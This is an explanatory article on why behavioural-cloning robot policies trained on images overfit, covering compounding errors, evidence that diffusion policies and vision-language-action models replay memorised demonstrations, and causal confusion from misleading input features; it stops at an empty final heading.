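# Overfitting in behavioural cloning from images, and what learning to predict the goal changes

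## What is behavioural cloning, and what does it mean to overfit to observations?

Behavioural cloning (BC) trains a robot, or any other agent, to do a task by copying recorded examples, called demonstrations, of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person or a hand-written program. BC uses ordinary supervised learning to train a neural network to predict what the expert did at a given moment from the sensor readings at that moment. It needs no reward signal or trial and error. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) traces learning to drive from camera images back to ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's road-following network of the late 1980s. BC is still popular, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) attributes to its simplicity, effectiveness and broad applicability.

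A simulated task from *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the parts of behavioural cloning. Two robot arms with spatulas have to scoop particles off a small work surface and carry them to two bowls, filling both equally. The particles start in a different random arrangement each time.

The *state* is the true physical situation, including where every particle lies, how the arms are positioned and which things are touching. The *observation* is the information the robot receives. For this task, *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) used a camera image of 96 by 96 pixels plus the positions and orientations of the arms' tips, so all information about the particles had to come from the image. The observation can differ a good deal from the state, since an image may show an object's shape but leave its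 mass, friction or contact with other things uncertain (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*).

The *policy*, written π, is the function from observation to action. An action here is twelve numbers, six for each arm. The first part of the policy's network, the *encoder*, turns the 9,216 pixels into a shorter list of numbers called features. The remaining layers compute the action from these features. In BC, the features can represent anything, as long as they lead to the right action on the training images.

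The expert in this task is a script that computes the geometric centre of the particles, moves the spatulas there, scoops, carries the load to a bowl and releases it. The script can compute this centre because it reads object positions from the simulator. The centre is an *oracle quantity*, a value that the expert or simulator has during training but that the policy does not receive in use.

### The loss

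Write D for the set of recorded pairs, each an observation o and the expert's action a. BC looks for the policy that minimises

L(π) = mean over (o, a) in D of −log π(a | o),

where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action. If that probability is 0.9, the pair adds about 0.11 to the sum; if it is 0.01, the pair adds 4.6. The mean gives every moment of every demonstration the same weight, including the many in which nothing much happens.

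For continuous actions such as arm positions, the usual loss is the squared error, the mean of ‖a − f(o)‖², where f(o) is the single action that the network outputs. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) gives both this loss and the negative log-likelihood, −log π(a | o). The squared error is a special case of the negative log-likelihood. If the policy's distribution over actions is a bell curve centred on f(o) with a fixed width σ, then −log π(a | o) equals ‖a − f(o)‖² / 2σ² plus a constant, so the same f minimises both.

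Squared error can work poorly when the expert responds to the same situation in different ways. If the pile lies midway between the bowls, and the expert goes left in half the demonstrations and right in the other half, the prediction with the lowest error is the average, which sends the spatula to the empty space in between. Florence and colleagues avoid this with an "implicit" policy, whose network scores candidate actions so that the policy can take the best one. But Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, found little such ambiguity in standard robot simulation benchmarks, where plain regression remains competitive.

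### Three tests of generalisation

A low loss on the training pairs is, by itself, weak evidence that the policy generalises. There are three ways to test the policy on something new, and they are easy to confuse.

1. **Held-out demonstrations.** Keep some of the expert's recordings out of training and compute the loss on them. This is the *validation loss*.
2. **The policy's own states.** Let the policy act. In such a *rollout*, every observation after the first depends on what the policy has already done. If the spatula drifts a centimetre to the left, the next image shows it where the expert never put it.
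3. **New layouts or appearances.** Change the table, the bowls, the lighting or the map. Now even the first observation of the rollout is unfamiliar.

Tests 2 and 3 both involve *distribution shift*, a difference between the observations the policy receives in training and those it receives in use. The policy's own errors cause the shift in one test, while changes in the environment cause it in the other.

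A good validation loss doesn't guarantee that a cloned policy will perform well, mainly because held-out demonstrations contain only states that the expert visited. Two policies can agree on all of those states and differ arbitrarily everywhere else. Feedback from the policy's own actions makes the problem worse. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that brakes whenever it was braking a moment ago. This rule predicts an expert driver's next action almost perfectly, but on the road it keeps the car braking after a single mistake.

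Codevilla and colleagues measured how closely prediction error tracks driving performance. They trained 45 driving models in one town of a simulator, varying the data, the network and the training procedure. Each model predicted only the steering angle, while the expert supplied throttle and brake. In a second town with unfamiliar weather, they measured each model's squared steering error on the expert's own drives and the share of 25 navigation trials it completed. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between the two had a magnitude of only 0.39. Both measurements came from the second town, so its new streets cannot explain the weak correlation. Of two models with similar prediction error, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the validation images included views from cameras angled to the left and right, which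 look more like what a car would record after drifting off course. This is what one would expect if the problem were the states missing from the expert's drives.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found an even weaker link when it evaluated 82 driving models on longer routes, using a score that penalises collisions and traffic violations. The correlations for two error measures fell from about 0.65 in the earlier work to 0.22 and 0.56. The newer evaluation is harder and scores different things, so its results are better read as a limit on how widely the earlier figures apply than as a failed replication.

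The same 2018 experiments show what happens when the scene changes as well. The first two rows below can be compared with each other, as can the last two, but other settings differ between the pairs.

| Training of the model | Squared error on expert drives, training town | Success, training town | Squared error on expert drives, new town | Success, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 hours of data | 0.0086 | 44% | 0.0481 | 0% |
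| 25 hours of data | 0.0007 | 76% | 0.0166 | 4% |
| No regularisation | 0.0014 | 92% | 0.0092 | 8% |
| Heavy dropout and altered images | 0.0013 | 88% | 0.0051 | 36% |

With 125 times as much data, the error in the training town fell twelvefold and success there rose from 44% to 76%. In the new town, success went from none of the 25 trials to one. The models in the last two rows are nearly indistinguishable in the training town on either measure and differ clearly only in the new town. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and altering the images means changing their contrast or brightness, blurring them or masking patches. Each trial counts for four percentage points, so small differences mean nothing here. The new town also came with new weather, so the figures don't show how much of the difference between towns is due to layout and how much to appearance.

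### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability, averaged over the states the expert visits, that the policy picks a different action from the expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that these errors can add a cost over the whole task that grows with the square of T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the bound on this extra cost as εT² and notes that the cost does grow that fast on some problems.

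The argument is short if the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert would, so its chance of making that mistake at a given step is at most its error rate on the expert's states at that step. These error rates sum to εT over the task, so the chance that the policy has made a mistake by any particular step is at most εT. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake has the maximum cost of 1. The expected extra cost of each step is then at most εT, so the total over T steps is at most εT².

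A policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time has an error rate of ε = 0.001. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) sum over when the first mistake happens. It falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. For a task of 100 steps, the sum is about 4.9 spoiled steps on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake spoiled only its own step. For 200 steps it is about 18.8, nearly four times as much for twice the length. The bound, εT², is 10 for the shorter task and 40 for the longer one.

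This is a worst case, and mistakes do less damage in many tasks. Ross and colleagues show that if the expert could get back on course within a few steps of a mistake, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But ε is now the error on the states that the *policy* reaches, which held-out demonstrations don't measure. Their algorithm, DAgger, targets this error directly. It runs the policy, asks the expert what it would have done in the states that came up, adds the answers to the data and trains again. Spencer and colleagues add that plain BC does very well on several popular benchmarks, and conclude that these benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors that roboticists run into.

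Errors can grow much faster for robot arms, whose actions are continuous. A predicted position never exactly matches the expert's, so error has to be measured by how far the policy strays rather than by counting wrong actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a policy's error in use can exceed its error on expert data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps disturbances on its own. The result applies to policies that are also smooth and deterministic, or nearly so. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth, as can plain BC if the demonstrations are spread widely enough.

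### Overfitting and memorisation

*Overfitting* is a growing gap between training and held-out performance, where the policy keeps improving on its training data while its held-out results stall or get worse. Because BC has three tests of generalisation, a claim that a policy overfits is incomplete unless it specifies which test showed the gap. A policy overfits to *observations* when the gap comes from details of the training images that don't matter for the task elsewhere, such as the grain of one table.

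Yang and colleagues trained a BC policy to navigate mazes. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time in the mazes it had trained on, but never in unseen mazes of the larger size they tried. Compounding errors alone can't explain this gap, because the policy could finish the mazes it had trained on.

*Memorisation*, by contrast, means that the policy reproduces stored training answers instead of applying a rule that holds for new observations. A nearest-neighbour policy is the purest example. It keeps every demonstration, finds the stored observation most like the current one and repeats the action that went with it. Florence and colleagues tested this on a simulated block-pushing task with 2,000 demonstrations. With image observations, it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 87% for squared-error BC and 100% for their implicit policy.

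Memorisation does not always produce a gap, though. If the stored examples lie close enough together, copying the action from the nearest one is almost always good enough. On a toy task of steering a particle to two goals in turn, the nearest-neighbour policy did well in one dimension but failed in higher ones with the same number of demonstrations. On one kitchen task from a standard robot benchmark, it scored slightly above squared-error BC (1.92 against 1.76). Memorisation may also work for camera images, because the images from a single task vary far less than their thousands of pixels suggest.

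A policy can also overfit without memorising its training images. For example, it might locate the pile by how much of the table's left edge the pile hides. This rule gives sensible answers for new images until someone moves the table. Florence and colleagues report a milder example. They trained a network with squared error to predict the coordinates of a green dot in an image. With 30 training images, the network located new dots reasonably well in the region between the training positions, which a lookup of 30 stored answers would do only coarsely, but it struggled outside that region. A gap in scores therefore does not by itself establish that a policy has memorised anything.

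One possible remedy is an *auxiliary objective*, which trains the network to predict something in addition to the action. This extra prediction isn't used to choose the action. In the sweeping task, the network might also predict the centre of the pile, in the hope that this forces the encoder's features to include that information. Another possible remedy is *early stopping*, which means using a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from before the end of training. Yang and colleagues used both in their sweeping comparison. Choosing a checkpoint requires a measure of performance, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may not be the one with the highest rollout success.

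## What is the evidence that policies trained on images memorise their demonstrations?

A policy that does badly in a new scene may also do badly on the configurations it trained on, so an experiment meant to show overfitting first has to show that the policy succeeds on those. This rules out a network too small to do the task, and the maze policy of the previous section passes the check. But a policy that learned a fragile rule, such as finding the pile by the table's edge, would pass too, so evidence of memorisation has to come from what the policy does when the scene changes. If its movements match a recorded demonstration, or the arm reaches for the place where an object stood in training, memorisation becomes the more likely explanation.

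### The cup experiments

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu et al., 2025) directly compares a robot arm's movements with its recorded demonstrations. The arm was running a diffusion policy, a popular kind of cloned policy whose network learns to remove random noise from the expert's action sequences. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the current camera images, until a usable sequence of actions remains.

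The task was to grasp a cup. The training data had one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions, spread evenly over the table except for a square in the middle, which was left empty. With only one demonstration per position, the policy never had to choose between different ways of grasping the cup at that position. Its images came from a fixed camera and another on the robot's wrist. After training, it grasped the cup at all 30 positions.

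To measure copying, the authors took each path that the policy produced, τᵣ, and found the closest training path, τ₁, and the second closest, τ₂. The similarity score is

S = 1 − s(τᵣ, τ₁) / s(τ₁, τ₂),

where s is the average distance between matched points on two paths. Suppose the two training paths lie 4 cm apart. If the policy's path is 0.2 cm from the closest one, S is 0.95. A path midway between the two scores 0.5, and an exact replay scores 1. The division matters because, where demonstrations lie close together, any sensible path would be near one of them. The score measures only copying, so a perfect replay of the wrong demonstration also gets 1.

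The authors then changed the scene in four ways:

- They placed the cup between training positions.
- They moved it slowly from one training position to another across the empty square.
- They moved it gradually out of the fixed camera's view.
- They left it at a training position but added objects such as a hammer or a roll of tape, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

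In every test, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its training paths. In the first test, where the cup stood between training positions, it replayed the demonstration for one of the four nearest. A policy that had learned how the movement depends on the cup's position should instead have blended neighbouring demonstrations. It should also have got steadily worse as the cup moved outside the area covered in training, and moved erratically when shown pictures of animals.

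In the tests with distractors, nearly all the close matches were to a single demonstration, which the paper interprets as a default that the policy falls back on. These tests are limited evidence for a default, because the cup was still at a training position and in five of seven altered scenes the policy chose the right demonstration for that position. The animal pictures also replaced only the fixed camera's image, so the wrist camera still had its usual view. The tests with a moved cup are better evidence of recall, because no stored path was exactly right for them.

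### Storing actions without storing images

A policy with a fixed set of movements can still handle new images, as long as its encoder matches each image to a suitable movement. The diffusion policy did this in the five scenes where it chose correctly despite the changes, but it failed to produce a movement between two stored ones. So the study is evidence that the policy memorised actions, but it doesn't show that the network memorised its training images.

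The paper checks this with a policy designed to work by recall, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). Its encoder turns the two camera images and, in one version, the gripper's pose into a short list of numbers. Training makes these numbers similar for two altered copies of the same moment and dissimilar for different moments. When the robot runs, ALT compares the current numbers with those stored for every moment of every demonstration and continues with the actions that followed the closest match, which makes it a nearest-neighbour policy. If no stored moment is similar enough, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar, and the robot can do something safe instead.

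ALT also grasped the cup at all 30 training positions. It took about 0.009 seconds to choose its actions, against 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy, and used 45.5 megabytes of memory instead of 5.3 gigabytes. Its perfect score proves that recall is enough to succeed at those positions, but any policy that had learned the task properly would also succeed there. The evidence that the diffusion network itself works by recall is therefore the similarity scores. The encoder still matters in a policy that only recalls. A search that compared raw pixels also identified the right demonstration for every training position, but it completed only 63.3% of the grasps.

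He and colleagues think that recall is useful when data are scarce. Diffusion policies typically have over 100 million parameters and learn from 50 to 200 demonstrations, too few to show how the right movement varies between situations. With so little data, it makes sense for the policy to replay a movement that worked and choose again as new images arrive. They also found that when they stopped training early, at the lowest validation loss, the policy could not reproduce its training movements accurately.

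They expect larger datasets to change this, and a toy experiment in which they trained networks to generate points on a star-shaped curve supports that expectation. A network with about 9.5 million parameters reproduced its training points and little else when given 20 examples, but recovered the whole star when given 100,000. With an ellipse, the network could fill in short gaps between neighbouring points even with the small dataset. The robot experiments all used small datasets, so they don't show how many demonstrations a real task would need before the policy stopped replaying them.

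*Training-free Behavior Cloning* (Adang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, describes a policy that keeps all its demonstrations and looks up stretches that resemble what the robot has just seen and done. It finds the weights, adding up to 1, that best reconstruct the robot's recent history from these stretches, then applies the same weights to the actions that followed them. Some weights can be negative, so the result can lie a little outside the range of the stored movements. A separately fitted correction reduces some of the remaining error. The paper reports that this policy is competitive with π0.5, a large robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, and sometimes better. A policy can therefore score well on these tasks while doing little more than blending similar recordings.

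### Changing one thing at a time

The cup study examined one task in detail. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) is older but covers eight tasks and tests different kinds of change separately. The tasks take place in a simple two-dimensional world where a robot drives to a marked region or pushes coloured blocks around, for example to line them up or sort them by colour. For each task, the policy learned from ten human demonstrations that all began from the same arrangement. Of the four tests shown below, one shifts everything slightly (by up to 5% of the possible range), one rearranges everything at random, one changes only the blocks' colours, and one changes only their shapes. Other tests varied the number of blocks or the physics, or combined several changes. A score of 0 is no better than doing nothing, and 1 matches a perfect demonstrator.

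| Method | Training arrangement | Slight shift | New layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| BC without altered training images | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| BC with a fixed view of the whole scene | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| BC trained on all tasks together | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

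GAIL, another imitation method, trains the policy in the environment while a second network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. GAIL's scores follow a similar pattern, so the problem isn't limited to BC.

Performance fell most on new layouts, and in some tasks the robot's behaviour looks like recall of the demonstrations. In a task that required pushing a block of the wrong colour out of its region, the robot drove in a similar forward arc wherever it started. But when a block's colour was unfamiliar, policies often froze or moved in the wrong direction, which suggests trouble recognising the block more than replay of an old route.

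BC also learned at least one rule that generalised. By default, the camera view moved and turned with the robot. When the task was to drive to a marked region, policies with this view tended to turn until the region was centred in the image and then drive forward, which works for many positions of the region. With a fixed view of the whole scene, the robot often spun in place or got stuck in a corner when the region had moved.

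BC scored only 0.64 on the training arrangement, so some of its poor performance on other arrangements comes from not having fully learned the tasks. The scores are also averages over tasks of very different difficulty, so small differences between rows mean little. Demonstrations from a single arrangement don't show how the robot should respond when the blocks are somewhere else.

In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, Song (2025) studied a BC policy that had mastered its training set. The agent had to walk to a given point inside simulated buildings from the Gibson collection, and at each step it received a camera image and the goal's position relative to itself. It learned from the shortest routes between 2,000 pairs of start and goal in each of four buildings. Song compared it with an agent trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error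 guided by a reward. Both agents used the same network design to choose actions.

The BC agent reached the goal about 96% of the time on pairs from its training set, but did worse on new pairs in the same buildings and in 14 new buildings. PPO beat it in both tests, with 96.75% success on the new pairs. Song then gave BC another 2,000 routes per building. BC's success rose to nearly 100% on the training pairs and also improved on new ones. It almost caught up with PPO on a measure that gives less credit for longer routes, but still reached the goal clearly less often.

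Song's explanation is that reinforcement learning can combine parts of failed attempts into new routes, while BC trains only on perfect routes. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. PPO also trained on the states that its own mistakes led to, which should reduce compounding errors whether or not it recombined anything. Its reward also depended on the true walking distance to the goal, taken from the building's map, and PPO failed completely without that part of the reward.

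### Vision-language-action models

The largest cloned policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers typically take a network already trained on images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations, so that it can act on camera images and a written instruction. Many VLAs are tested on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated manipulation tasks, where success rates above 90% are common. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects moved almost imperceptibly. A high score therefore shows that a model can do these tasks, but not how well it would handle a new scene.

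Zhou and colleagues therefore altered the scenes. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup, although the instruction still asked for salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for its usual place and closed on air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement. These are individual examples, but the team also measured how success changes as the object is moved farther. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while the newer π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4.

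In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the failures of six VLAs by recording where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the requested object with another, five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been. π0.5 usually did so too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Over three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, the models' average success after such swaps ranged from 0% to 31.7%, compared with 85% to 98% on the original benchmark.

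Either the scene or the instruction could be triggering the remembered movement. An experiment to separate the two kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went where the scene's original task would have taken them. π0, π0-FAST and, in most attempts, π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in the demonstrations for that object.

Despite this recall, π0.5 can also find the object. The instruction can influence the network's actions directly or through the image features, which combine the object's name with information from the camera image. Zhang and colleagues moved the object and then blocked one route at a time. By a stricter count of successes, the intact model reached the object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image features reduced that number to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64.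 In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts.

Information about the object's new position does affect π0.5's actions, but a memorised position usually outweighs it. Strengthening the influence of the image route and removing that of the direct route raised success on one group of tasks with swapped objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, without retraining. Remedies that try to get a goal's position into the encoder's features may therefore not be enough, because a policy can have that information and still send the arm somewhere else.

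*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of changes on ten models. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of them.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Camera position or angle | 1.1 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |
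| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |

Most models' performance fell furthest when the camera was moved or the robot's starting pose was changed. A wrist camera helped a lot when the other camera moved, presumably because its view of the gripper stayed the same. Failure under a new camera angle is evidence of overfitting to observations, but the policy needn't be recalling its demonstrations, since one that computes positions correctly for one viewpoint would also fail from another.

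OpenVLA-OFT's tolerance of reworded instructions is also less impressive than it looks. On one group of tasks, its success rate barely changed when the instruction was deleted, and fell nearly to zero when it was asked for a different object in the same scene.

Changing the object layout lowered scores less than swapping objects did because the tests differ. Some LIBERO-Plus layouts only add irrelevant objects, which several models largely ignored, while others move the target, which lowered scores much more. When Zhang and colleagues ran π0 on both benchmarks, it succeeded in 76.9% of attempts with the LIBERO-Plus layouts and 7.5% with swapped objects.

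Published scores for the same model can also differ. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its π0.5 scores from earlier work: 96.9% on LIBERO, 20.8% with swapped objects and 0.75% when the instruction asks for a new task in a familiar scene. Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 themselves and got 31.7% with swapped objects and 29.6% on new tasks. They left out LIBERO's group of longest tasks, but even if π0.5 had failed all of them, its averages would be about 24% and 22%. The two sets of scores are therefore roughly similar for swapped objects but very different for new tasks. Until someone explains the difference, the 0.75% figure is a poor basis for conclusions.

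Tang and colleagues compare these scores with those of their own model, a general reasoning model with 27 billion parameters that learned robot control by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. It scored lower on LIBERO, at 74.4%, but lost only about 17 points each with swapped objects and with new tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes what the camera sees, it lost 12.2 points and π0.5 lost 11.2. We would expect this pattern if imitation makes a policy brittle mainly when the correct movement changes. But the model also reasons at length before every move and builds on a different network, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

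Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus overall, but they still often fail when the camera moves. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across all changes, 2.1 points ahead of π0.5, and 96.2% with a new starting pose, but only 60.9% with a moved camera. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus, where it reaches about 94% with new backgrounds or lighting, 65.67% with a moved camera and 60.77% with a new starting pose. Progress is uneven, and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a new model whose success falls by 78.8 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moves.

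### How much more varied data helps

Variety in the demonstrations narrows these gaps. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) examines how well policies for tasks such as pouring water work in new places and with new objects. Generalisation improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments or objects, so each doubling gave roughly the same proportional gain. Going from four training kitchens to eight would therefore help about as much, proportionally, as going from forty to eighty.

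To test whether more varied demonstrations would help a VLA, Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful ones in varied versions of the LIBERO scenes and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its overall success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so the network could learn to handle many of the camera changes it had failed on before. Success with a new starting pose for the robot rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same automated process produced the training and test scenes, which probably makes these gains larger than they would be for unplanned changes. The model also had more demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

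Other results suggest that adding data without adding variety helps less. In the driving experiments of the previous section, much more data from a single town hardly helped in a new one. The variety also has to be of the right kind. Training on all the MAGICAL tasks together exposed the policy to more colours, but its score with new colours fell from 0.39 to 0.30, possibly because it used colour to tell the tasks apart. In Song's navigation experiments, training in four buildings instead of one helped both agents in new buildings but made them worse at new routes in the buildings they had trained in. Song suspects that similar pairs of start and goal require different routes in different buildings, and that a larger network with more data might resolve the conflict.

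What a model learns before it trains on the task's own demonstrations may also matter. π0 and π0.5 started from the same image-and-text network and finished training on the same LIBERO demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues measured which parts of the image each network linked to an object's name. When the object moved, the link followed it in π0.5 but not in π0, and this difference existed before either model had trained on LIBERO. Zhou and colleagues attribute π0.5's greater tolerance of moved objects to more diverse training data and a larger network, but their tests cannot separate the two explanations.

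## Why does copying actions lead a network to the wrong features?

The LIBERO models reached for the place where a bottle used to stand, which their training had never penalised. The bottle stood in almost the same place in every demonstration, so "go to the bottle" and "go to this spot" required the same movements. Both rules therefore get the same loss, even though they rely on different parts of the image.

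A 96 by 96 image contains far more numbers than an action, and a vast number of functions from images to actions give the same actions for a few thousand training images. Which of these functions training produces depends partly on the network, the training algorithm and the form of the inputs, none of which is related to the expert's reasons for acting.

### A policy with two inputs

A policy with two inputs and one action is enough to show the problem. Let g be the position of the goal along a line and b the position of a background object. The policy receives the pair (g, 3b), and the right action is g. The factor of 3 makes the background object show up more strongly in the input, as a large or brightly coloured object might in an image. In every demonstration, the background object happened to be at the goal, so b = g.

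A linear policy with weights w₁ and w₂ outputs w₁g + 3w₂b. On the training data this equals (w₁ + 3w₂)g, so any weights with

w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

fit perfectly. The weights (1, 0) use only the goal, (0, 1/3) use only the background object, and infinitely many others use both.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, selects one of these fits. Each step changes the weights by a multiple of a training input, and every training input is a multiple of (1, 3). If the weights start at zero, they therefore stay on the line through (1, 3), and the only perfect fit on that line is (1, 3)/10. This is also the perfect fit with the smallest weights, as measured by w₁² + w₂². The trained policy outputs

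0.1g + 0.9b.

The policy's output is correct on every demonstration, including held-out ones where b = g. But if the background object moves to the opposite side (b = −g), the output is −0.8g and the robot goes the wrong way. If b becomes unrelated to g, and both have mean zero and equal variance, the policy's mean squared error is 1.62 times that of a policy that always outputs zero.

More demonstrations with b = g don't help, because each gives the same equation. A single demonstration where b differs from g would determine the weights, because only (1, 0) fits both kinds. Training the network to also predict the goal, a remedy that later sections examine, would not help in this example, because b predicts the goal as well as g does.

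If the policy instead receives (g, b/3), which contains the same information, the smallest perfect fit outputs 0.9g + 0.1b. When b = −g, this gives 0.8g, which is at least in the right direction. Training and validation error are zero with either scaling, so we can't tell from either error which policy is better.

### Rescaling the inputs of a robot policy

Park and Levine (2026) found in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that much larger networks can behave in a similar way. They built OCBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that they also use to study overfitting. Like human demonstrators, its scripted experts move smoothly, vary their grasps and sometimes make mistakes. The simulator can generate up to 200,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, so a policy can train on a continuous stream of new demonstrations, and if it still fails, the reason isn't a shortage of data.

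This experiment gave the policies numbers describing the state instead of images, and compared four ways of scaling those numbers. One used scales chosen by hand, and another gave every number the same range. The other two started from equal ranges, then multiplied the spatial coordinates by 0.1 or by 10. All four versions carry the same information. On both tasks tested, training and validation errors were almost indistinguishable, but success rates differed substantially.

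To see where the policies differed, Park and Levine ran them on one of the tasks. At each state a policy reached, the scripted expert made a new plan, and the researchers measured how far the policy's action was from the expert's. This error differed between the scalings and tracked success better than validation error did. The policies were therefore nearly equivalent on the expert's states but differed on the states they reached themselves.

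The measure counts a different but equally good way of doing the task as an error. The results also average only two training runs per setting. The experiment shows that the scale of a feature can matter, but not how much it matters for a camera-based policy, because nobody sets the scale of each feature by hand when the input is images.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

In the two-input example, the background object stood at the goal by coincidence. Other misleading correlations arise because the expert's actions affect what the camera sees next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) named this problem *causal confusion* and illustrates it with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light and get a low training loss. But on the road, it brakes only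 if the light is already on. A network with the dashboard masked has to use another clue, such as the pedestrian in front of the car, and drives better.

De Haan and colleagues divide the contents of an observation into causes, which influence the expert's action, and nuisance variables, which don't. A nuisance variable such as the brake light can still be correlated with the action because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. This correlation holds while the expert is driving, and therefore in held-out demonstrations, but it can break once the policy is driving.

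To test this, they added the expert's previous action to the observations in several standard control tasks. In three Atari games, they drew it on the screen as a small digit. Policies trained without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up, although all the policies had near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit had the lower validation loss but also the lower score.

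They also cite an earlier driving experiment by other researchers, in which some policies received the car's recent path as well as an overhead image. Adding the path improved the validation measure from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better). But the distance driven fell from 269 to 145, and collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, though with a wide spread.

Statistics from the demonstrations may not reveal which input is the nuisance. In a task where a car climbs a hill, the two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action, and the previous action, which had been added as an input, carried 0.65. A standard test for causes checks whether an input still adds information once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs then added less than 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none was a cause. The test fails here because the car's current state follows from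 its previous state and action, so it adds almost no information even when the expert relies on it.

De Haan and colleagues propose finding the right features by experiment. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs masked, then ran it with different subsets and kept the inputs that led to high rewards. On two of the simpler tasks, this found the true causes after tens of attempts. The method requires each input to represent one thing, which individual pixels don't, so for the Atari games they first trained a separate network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers.

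Spencer and colleagues, whose example of the braking car appears in the first section, do not accept the causal explanation. They attribute such failures to distribution shift made worse by feedback. The two accounts are compatible, since a nuisance variable does no harm until its correlation with the right action breaks, but they lead to different remedies. DAgger is the natural solution if the problem is missing states, while fixing the choice of inputs requires finding out which ones matter.

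*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved under either name. It lists cases where distracting objects mislead visual policies or large robot models tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint. Each case has needed its own fix or expensive queries to the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) illustrates the aim with a robot handling a cube, where the action should depend on the cube's shape and location and not on its surroundings.

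### Copying the last action

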